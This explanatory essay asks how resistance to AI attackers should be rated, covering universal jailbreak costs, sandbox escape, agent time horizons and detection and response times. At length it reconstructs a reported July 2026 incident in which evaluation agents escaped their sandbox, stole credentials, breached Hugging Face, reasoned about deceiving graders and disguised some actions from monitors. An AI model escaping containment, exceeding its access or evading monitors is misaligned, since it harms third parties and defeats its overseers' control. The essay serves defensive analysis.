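The spring results are already old for this field. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built, a mock network for practising attacks. The test doesn't measure container escape, but models that can beat it are likely to be at least as good at escaping as the models from the spring.

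Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat an ordinary container as sufficient by default. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it. Trail of Bits, a security company, reports in its post *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that in August 2026 an agent got out of an ordinary virtual machine in a run of about 12 hours but did not get out of a purpose-built minimal one in the time it had. Time is the right unit for a rating, but one attacker and two set-ups are not enough to establish one.

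### Hours of expert work to defeat a safeguard

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, while safeguards limit what a model will do for its user. The model may refuse a request, or a second model may check the answer before the user sees it. A jailbreak is a way round these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Since they all fail, a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which safeguards are stronger, so AISI also records how much expert time each jailbreak took.

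AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to comply reliably with requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with the second. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

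This is one of the few published measurements in AI security that resembles a safe rating, because a skilled attacker worked against a real product and somebody recorded the time. But the expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and the seven hours developing a new attack, so the two times measure different work. If somebody published the second attack, others might also get past the stronger model's safeguards in minutes until its developer fixed the problem. In the terms Yee used for software flaws, most of the seven hours probably went to discovery and engineering, which an attacker has to do only once.

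Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and AISI chose a subject that developers defend unusually well. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that safeguards lasted five hours against biological misuse and 10 minutes against other harmful content. A customer who heard only the five-hour figure could badly overestimate how well a model's safeguards would stop somebody asking for help with fraud. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team that tests models by attacking them, also found that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

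The differences seem to come mostly from how much work each developer puts into its defences. AISI found that general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so a developer can't count on its next model being harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

AISI's times are for experts, and it expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack. The times also don't show whether the model's answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them to make a working weapon.

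### Are there figures for 2026?

AISI planned to publish regular editions of its trends report, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the list of posts on its website included no second edition by late October 2026. The closest thing to an updated time is in a May 2026 New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It reported that Davies and his team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours.

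The drop from seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards got weaker, because the seven-hour test was about biology. Davies gave a figure of 10 minutes for harmful content outside biology, so six hours may even mean that OpenAI had extended its stronger protection to hacking. But the 10-minute and six-hour figures come from different tests, and the newspaper gives few details.

Expert hours may also be becoming outdated as a measure of resistance. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an expert spends one hour setting up a program that then runs for sixty hours, neither figure obviously measures how well the safeguard resisted.

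The research organisation FAR.AI measures resistance in money rather than time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack FAR.AI ran, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. All four models were on the market in the same month, so a model's date is a poor guide to how long its safeguards will last.

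Like the label on a TL-30 safe, the $14,000 figure is a minimum under the conditions of the test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which got the model to help with cyberattacks. Both reports can be true, because the attack may have cost more than $14,000 to develop or used an approach that FAR.AI didn't try.

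Developers also publish refusal rates, which are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement per request, but if each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past GPT-6 Astra, compared with more than 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

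GPT-5.6 Sol has a low refusal rate but did well in FAR.AI's test. The results probably differ because OpenAI's figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses separate programs, called classifiers, to screen for abuse, and looks for misuse afterwards. If someone made ten attempts from one account, OpenAI might close it before the tenth. The safeguard's resistance would then depend partly on how quickly OpenAI noticed the attempts.

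## In what unit should resistance to an AI attacker be stated?

Researchers have reported the resistance of sandboxes and safeguards in expert hours, tokens, dollars and success rates, and nobody can reliably convert one into another. An operator who needs to know whether the on-call engineer will respond in time wants a figure in clock time, but that is the unit an attacker can change most easily.

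| Unit | What it measures well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert hours | How difficult the attack is | How quickly and reliably an AI agent can carry it out |
| An agent's clock time | How long staff have to respond | How fast the model runs and how many copies are working |
| Tokens | Computing effort, at any speed | Differences between models, and whether the effort went into one long attempt or many short ones |
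| Dollars | What the attacker must spend | How soon the attack succeeds, and how fast prices are falling |
| Number of agents | How widely the attacker can spread the work | How long each agent works and how capable it is |

### Why clock time is unstable

An agent's speed depends on the hardware that runs it. Suppose an attack requires an agent to write two million tokens, one after another. At 50 tokens a second this takes about 11 hours, and at 500 it takes just over one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. It gives no exact times, because they vary so much with the company running the model and the software around it. A sandbox's resistance could therefore drop from 11 hours to about one if the same agent ran on faster chips, even with no new flaw in the sandbox.

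The number of agents can matter even more. Suppose that finding a flaw takes one agent 100 hours on average and that the search is memoryless, like the students' standard attacks in the Swedish experiments, so failed attempts bring the agent no closer. If n agents search independently, the chance that at least one of them has found the flaw after t hours is:

**P(found) = 1 − e^(−nt/100)**

The average wait with n agents is 100/n hours, so 100 agents take one hour on average. They have a 63% chance of finding the flaw within that hour and a 95% chance within three. An operator can be 95% sure that the flaw will stay unfound for about five hours against one agent, but for only about three minutes against 100. The faster attack costs no more, because the attacker pays for about 100 agent-hours either way.

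Some work can't be split up like this. METR distinguishes a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, which a thousand agents could share out, from debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Suppose that after finding the flaw, an agent needs six more hours for steps that each depend on the one before:

| Agents | Average time to find the flaw | Average time to escape |
|---|---|---|
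| 1 | 100 hours | 106 hours |
| 10 | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| 100 | 1 hour | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 36 seconds | Just over 6 hours |

The sequential steps set a floor of six hours, however many agents the attacker adds. Faster chips would still lower it.

Splitting a token budget among many agents can also make an attack fail. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so thirty agents with a million tokens each would probably all have failed.

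The formula also assumes that the agents' searches are independent, but those of identical copies often aren't. METR found that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt at a randomly chosen task has a 50% chance of success. Ten attempts raise this only to about 67%, whereas ten independent attempts at 50% each would raise it to 99.9%.

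A sandbox that one copy can never break may therefore hold against a hundred copies. But the attacker can vary the search by using several models or giving each copy different instructions. Agents that share notes could do better than independent ones, because they don't have to repeat each other's failures.

Attackers will probably be able to run more agents each year. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the world's capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. One attacker would control a tiny share of these, but a rating against 20 copies could soon seem undemanding.

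### Finding a flaw and using it again

Yee's distinction between discovering a flaw and running the finished attack matters even more when an operator has many identical sandboxes. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and an agent needs 100 hours to break out of the first but can then use the same method on each of the others in ten seconds. A single agent could open the other 999 in less than three hours, and 999 agents could open them in ten seconds. Dividing the total effort by the number of sandboxes gives about six minutes each, which is far less than the first one took and far more than any of the others.

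An operator also needs to know where the search happens. An agent with no outside help has to look for a flaw from inside the sandbox, so monitors have up to 100 hours to notice. An outsider who can download the same sandbox software can search a private copy for as long as needed. If that outsider then plants the method in a web page that the agent reads, monitors have ten seconds to notice. Even a hint about the type of weakness can save an attacker much of the search, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5.

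Until the operator installs a patch, the sandbox lasts only ten seconds against anyone who knows the method. The patch makes that method useless, but it doesn't necessarily restore resistance to 100 hours, because the next flaw may be easier or harder to find. A single figure would hide these differences, so a label should give one time for an attacker who starts without a method and another for an attacker who already has one.

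### Tokens and expert hours

Counting tokens avoids the problem of speed, since the count doesn't depend on how fast the chip runs. Token counts also bear some relation to human effort. AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Tasks that take people longer generally needed more tokens, though with a lot of variation.

As a rough guide, AISI says that agents use thousands of tokens on work that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. AISI also describes the relationship as roughly proportional, but these figures don't fit that easily, since a 40-hour working week is only 40 times as long as an hour while the token count rises about a thousandfold. The figures are too loose to convert a token budget into expert hours on a label.

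Some models also achieve more than others with the same number of tokens. According to UK AISI, many older models stopped improving after a modest number of tokens because they lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of long attempts and solve some tasks with fewer tokens. So a rating such as "resists 50 million tokens" needs to name the model. It is also a weak claim if the attacker's success rate was still rising when the tokens ran out.

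Expert hours have the advantage of describing an attack's difficulty without depending on any AI model. To use them in a rating, an operator needs to know how likely a given model is to succeed at an attack of that difficulty. Researchers already measure something close to this.

### Time horizons

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results, with longer tasks having a lower chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A common way to write such a curve is:

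**P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (T/H)^b)**

T is how long the task takes a person, H is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in only ten minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the same method for hacking tasks but reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

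In an invented example, escaping from a sandbox takes an expert eight hours, an agent's 50% horizon is two hours, and b is 1. The formula gives the agent a 20% chance of escape. A later model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 67% chance. The sandbox's rating would still be eight expert hours, because the barrier hasn't changed.

This makes expert hours a good unit for the barrier, but they convert only roughly into a chance of escape. A horizon is an average over many tasks, and the GPT-5 results show that an agent may always solve a particular task or never solve it. Similarly, in SandboxEscapeBench, the newest models did better on the tasks that experts expected to take longer.

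Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR-style results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A vendor that raised a sandbox's resistance from 3 expert minutes to 30 would have improved it very little against an AI attacker.

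### How fast are horizons growing?

METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. AISI estimated the doubling time for hacking at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed both trends.

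These estimates depend on how many tokens the testers allow. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the leading models' 80% horizon from about two hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a rating based on low-budget tests would probably become outdated sooner than its publisher expected.

The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon in METR's data was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

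The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with this kind of uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An operator can therefore trust the horizons' growth rate more than any particular number of hours.

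Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also disputes the growth in horizons. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about real work done in-house. For the leading models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

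His explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. This difference probably matters less for escapes than for most office work, because an agent can usually tell whether it has got out. AISI found that extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work, such as by testing an exploit. But AISI's simulated networks lack the active defenders that a well-run sandbox has, so measured horizons could overstate how well agents would do against one.

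Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in an August 2026 essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y is the vertical axis of a chart). He argues that benchmark scores may show that one model is better than another without showing how many times better. If so, a doubled horizon is good evidence that a sandbox has become weaker, but not that it is half as strong.

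### If resistance halved every few months

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a sandbox's resistance halves whenever the time horizon doubles. If it starts at R₀ and halves every d months, then after t months it is:

**R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−t/d)**

With d = 4, a sandbox that holds for eight hours today would hold for one hour in a year's time. The table applies three of the measured doubling times as well:

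| Months to halve (d) | Resistance today | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 8 hours | 2 h 31 min | 48 min |
| 4 | 8 hours | 2 h 50 min | 1 hour |
| 4.7 | 8 hours | 3 h 18 min | 1 h 22 min |
| 8 | 8 hours | 4 h 45 min | 2 h 50 min |

Nobody has measured a sandbox losing strength at these rates. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not its speed, so a model with twice the horizon may take just as long to carry out an attack that the older model could already do. The formula also assumes that the trend continues, that it applies to escapes, and that the attacker's budget stays the same.

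The smooth decline is probably the least realistic part. A sandbox that no available model can break might seem to last indefinitely, then fall in ten minutes to the next release. Some sandboxes might last longer against a newer model, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. A tester who used only the newest model could therefore miss an older model that is more likely to get out.

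The formula also assumes the sandbox stays the same for a year, although its makers will fix flaws. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. If defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, resistance could rise. The table is therefore not a forecast, but it does give a reason to retest often.

### A rating in dollars loses value too

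A rating in dollars reflects both token prices and the model's efficiency. But AI work is getting cheaper so fast that a figure like FAR.AI's $14,000 for a universal jailbreak needs a date.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If attacks got cheaper at the average rate, resistance rated at $14,000 would fall to about $1,080 after a year, halving every 3.2 months.

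Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. After a year, an attack costing $14,000 would cost about $190 at the first rate and $3,000 at the second. If attacks follow the same pattern, ratings would go out of date fastest for barriers that only the newest models can break.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a five- to tenfold fall per year, which would leave a cost of $1,400 to $2,800. It also cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold rate on one maths benchmark and only a 3.2-fold rate on another. The cost of escaping from a sandbox could fall at a different rate again, because the five benchmarks in Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, cover maths, science and games of skill, not hacking. If an attack also needs a person's time, that part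 of its cost won't fall nearly as fast.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies are losing money, so part of the fall in prices comes from investor subsidies. This matters for studying the technology's true cost, but an attacker pays the subsidised price like everybody else, so the objection matters for a rating only if the subsidy ends.

### What the label would have to state

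Clock time is still the best headline figure for an operator planning a response, but it has a definite meaning only if the label fixes the attacker and the budget. An invented example might read:

*Tested on 1 December 2026 against 20 copies of model M, version 3, running in parallel at 100 tokens a second. Each copy had 50 million tokens and no inside knowledge. Chance of escape within eight hours: 5%. Time to escape with a known method: 40 seconds.*

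The model's version matters because a developer can improve a model without changing its name. For example, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had solved before. Stating the number of copies and their speed on the label keeps a vendor from getting a longer resistance time by testing with one slow agent. The label could also give the cost of the attack in dollars on the day of the test, and an estimate in expert hours so that buyers can compare sandboxes tested against different models.

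The label needs a date even if the sandbox never changes, because newer models may be stronger and more people may gain access to models as capable as the named attacker. In July 2026, AISI found that recent models with freely downloadable weights performed about as well at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. A sandbox rated against a model that only a few companies can use today may, within a year, be attacked by an equally capable model that anybody can run on their own hardware, which is one reason for an expiry date.

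## How quickly are escaping AI agents detected and stopped?

Detecting and stopping escaped agents can take far longer than the eight hours on the example label. In July 2026, about 276 hours passed between OpenAI's agents reaching the internet and the alert that led the company to act. The company began shutting the agents down five and a half hours after that alert.

### Six stages between an escape and a shutdown

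The time taken to stop an escaping agent can be split into detection and response. Detection time starts when the agent does something it shouldn't. A system logs the event, a program or a person flags the record as suspicious, and detection ends when somebody with the power to act is notified. Response time covers judging whether the flag is serious and, if so, acting to stop the agent. The July breach involved failures at several of these steps.

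### How long do intruders usually go unnoticed?

Companies have been slow to notice human intruders. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone found out, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases of North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities. The IT workers may be the closer comparison for an AI agent, since both start with legitimate access and are expected to be on the network.

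Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide in edge devices, such as routers, that usually lack standard monitoring. Detection fails in these cases because the activity isn't logged, so a better alarm at a later stage wouldn't help. Some intruders stay for nearly 400 days, and a company that deletes its logs after 90 days can't work out how they got in.

The figures cover only intrusions that somebody found and asked Mandiant to investigate, so the true median could be longer. In 48% of the cases, the first evidence came from outside the victim's organisation.

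Criminals need far less time to do damage. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system. For criminal groups in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike reports that the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes a case in which data theft began within four minutes of the break-in.

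Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which might install ransomware. Mandiant's median time before this hand-off fell even more steeply, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, since there may be no time to wait for a more alarming one.

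Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. This ratio is rough because it compares a median from one company's cases with an average from another's, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had more than one chance to catch its agents before July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, the agents first gained unintended internet access through an internal service on 26 May. The service supplied software packages to agents in sandboxes, which had also turned it into a message board.

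An internal team saw the warning in late May but did not get past noticing it. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

The next warning did reach the right people. On 26 June at 20:15 UTC, agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator access to the service. On 27 June, at most about 28 hours later, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

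This was fast detection by the standards of Mandiant's cases, but the alert was misjudged, so the speed didn't help. The agents were attacking the environment around the test as well as the targets inside it. Because their task was to hack, it may have seemed reasonable at the time to read an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working.

The June alert got no attention, and the agents kept their administrator access for more than a week. Their heavy use of the service crashed it late on 4 July. Staff restoring it the next day noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50, nearly nine days after the agents had become administrators.

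Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, says more bluntly that they "should have".

### From the repair to the breach

Once staff understood that they had a security incident, they worked quickly. They took the service offline, removed the agents' shared credential from new work and blocked the known flaw. They had a rebuilt version online at 01:16 on 6 July, 5 hours and 26 minutes after opening the incident. The repair held for 46 hours and 50 minutes, until agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 on 8 July through a flaw that nobody had known about.

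That figure probably overstates how long the agents needed. Cyber evaluations resumed only on 7 July, so their agents had at most about 24 hours to work before the first success. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, so some other workload may have started earlier.

The agents were also unusually well prepared. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet, and found that this kind of probing increased during training. A model trained without that access might have taken longer.

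The end point depends on how failure is defined. The first outside page the agents reached was only a public list of software bugs. If failure means large-scale use of their route to the internet, which began at 08:46 on 9 July, the interval is 79 and a half hours. No single figure here could serve as a label's resistance time, because OpenAI doesn't say how many agents were working in those hours.

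The main events after that were:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | 0 |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board | 15 h 55 min |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face credentials | 57 h 35 min |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First internal data leaves Hugging Face's systems | 76 h 32 min |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action in the attack on Hugging Face | 134 h 8 min |
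| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | 275 h 57 min |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation | 281 h 31 min |

The times are less precise than they look. OpenAI dates the agents' first commands on another company's cloud service to 08:30 on 9 July, but Hugging Face's reconstruction puts them at 04:01, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A few hours matter little when detection took eleven and a half days.

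### Eleven and a half days without an alert

For the delay to exceed the time taken for detection and response, the agents would have had to take another 205 hours, or eight and a half days, to get data out of Hugging Face. This assumes the alert would have come at the same time, which is doubtful because the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger it. The alert came because agents had attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where the monitoring tool detected their unusual use of credentials. If they had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have found out even later.

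Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day, according to Fortune, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents on 20 July, four days after the announcement.

Strangely, eleven and a half days is slightly better than Mandiant's median. But the typical intruder tries to hide, and these agents made a great deal of noise. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.)

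OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company used them on much of its internal work, including most of its coding agents, but didn't run them on these evaluations, so they could not have detected this attack.

Agents were still gaining access when the alert finally came. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the evaluation, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine outside their container and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool, so an agent might have been able to interfere with the alert.

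The time of the alert may explain some of the delay. It came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, which was 5:03 in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The June alert came on a Saturday, and staff opened the 5 July incident on the Sunday of a holiday weekend. Agents work through every weekend, so this timing can matter even if they don't choose it.

OpenAI's response time also depends on what counts as "stopped". It was five and a half hours if measured to 00:55 on 20 July, when staff deleted the new administrator account, about eight hours after an agent had created it. It was four days if measured to 23 July, by which time they had shut down all the known work using that family of models, and ten days if measured to 29 July, when they found and shut down one more version.

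The last attack, on 19 July, was easier because the earlier agents had left behind a stolen key and the code for using it. Agents running a different model found both and regained administrator access.

### The alert that woke nobody at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did, but its alarm failed at a later stage. On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) recommended as a crash course in modern attack and defence. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a link-blog entry, quotes it at length. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, including about two and a half days inside its own systems.

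That works out to one action every 22 seconds. On 11 July, the busiest day, noze counts 7,677, or one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, which made the defenders' job harder because the few successes were hidden among thousands of failures. Staff had to connect many weak signals from several systems while new ones kept arriving.

Hugging Face's software apparently did connect the signals. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that a language model sorts its security records to separate real threats from daily noise, and that the combined signals exposed the attack. According to TryHackMe, a security training company, the later timeline showed that the system didn't raise the alert's severity or call the on-call team, which delayed the response. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* gives the same account and calls the problem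 an escalation bug rather than a blind spot.

noze instead reports that the signals never came together during the attack. Hugging Face's first account supports the other version, and so does the remedy it chose. It changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages somebody within minutes, on any day of the week. Had its detector been unable to connect the signals, a pager would not have fixed the problem.

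It is less certain how long the alert went unnoticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Data first left its systems early on a Saturday, and the agents' last action came on the Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut their network access. On the Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". These accounts are consistent if the software flagged the attack on Saturday and people found the alert on Monday, in which case most of the response time passed over the weekend before anyone saw the alert.

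The agents first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 that Saturday and controlled several by 17:58. In under 13 hours, they went from one machine to administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. If an alert had paged staff that afternoon and they had responded within an hour or two, the damage could have been much smaller.

### OpenAI's half-hour targets

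OpenAI has since set targets for two of the six stages. Its chain-of-thought monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity becoming evident. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and those people must pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Together, these targets allow up to an hour between a flag and the decision to pause. They are goals rather than measured times, and they don't cover the time before the monitor flags anything or the time needed to carry out the pause. The average criminal in CrowdStrike's data would have moved to a second machine in about half that hour. At their 11 July rate, the agents would have taken about 320 more actions.

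Whether an hour is quick enough depends mostly on which event sets off the alarm. An alert when the agents first reached the internet would have left more than three days before any data left Hugging Face. An alert when they found the 14 working credentials would have left 19 hours. When they prepared the attack on the morning of 11 July, 86 minutes remained. A response that meets the new targets would fit in that time if the pause itself is quick, but the five and a half hours that OpenAI took on 19 July would not. When they launched the attack, three minutes remained, which is too short for any realistic human response.

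Under the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, the evaluation should stop unless somebody can show that the alert is false. This is an improvement on June, when the evaluation carried on by default, even if staff were unsure. Staff would need to apply the rule strictly, however, because a true alert can look harmless, as the June one apparently did.

### Would the new monitors have caught the July attack?

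OpenAI says that if its present monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would put the alert no later than 04:38 on 10 July, five hours before the agents found the credentials they used. Something earlier would therefore have had to trigger it, such as the message board, the internet access or the break-in on another company's cloud service on 9 July.

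The statement is plausible for an attack this open. OpenAI found that the agents reasoned very explicitly about deceiving the graders, and some wrote that what others were doing was clearly hacking. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. If a poor monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of them, independently, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

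The flags would not really be independent, and a single careful agent would give the monitor far fewer chances.

A more serious reason for caution is that, during its investigation, OpenAI specifically improved its monitor's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. It then found that its monitors were very effective at flagging activity related to the incident. This shows the monitor can recognise an attack its designers have studied, but the next attack may look different. A fairer test would use attacks the designers haven't seen.

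The independent investigators didn't settle the matter because OpenAI's planned improvements were outside the scope of their work. They did find that agents had disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which raises concern about the records that monitors read. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if the monitors read a separate record, in which case the protection depends on agents being unable to reach it.

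OpenAI similarly claims that the safety classifiers it uses in its products would have flagged the evaluation as unsafe. The company had switched them off because they block high-risk hacking, and hacking was the agents' assigned task. The claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier that flags the whole evaluation can't distinguish an escaping agent from one following instructions.

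Hatagale suggests a test that would expose this weakness. A company could replay the recorded attack on Hugging Face, note which action first sets off its alarm, and check whether ordinary work also sets it off. An alarm that goes off at action 4,000 is much more useful than one that goes off at action 11,000, unless it also goes off regularly during ordinary work.

### Should the shutdown be automatic?

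The surest way to shorten the judgement stage is to automate it. OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. In the meantime, it is building a system that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to a page within a short time, so a missed page would delay the shutdown by minutes instead of hours.

The objection is that alarms are often wrong. Suppose that an operator runs 20,000 agents a day, close to the scale of the July evaluations, and that ten of them really try to escape. A monitor that catches 90% of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other agents (both rates are invented) would raise nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of the alarms would be real. Spending half an hour on each alarm would take about 55 hours of work a day, which would require seven people working full shifts every day of the week.

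Automatic shutdown can still make sense at 8%. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping at once is cheaper on average when:

**p × L > (1 − p) × C**

which is the same as:

**p > C ÷ (C + L)**

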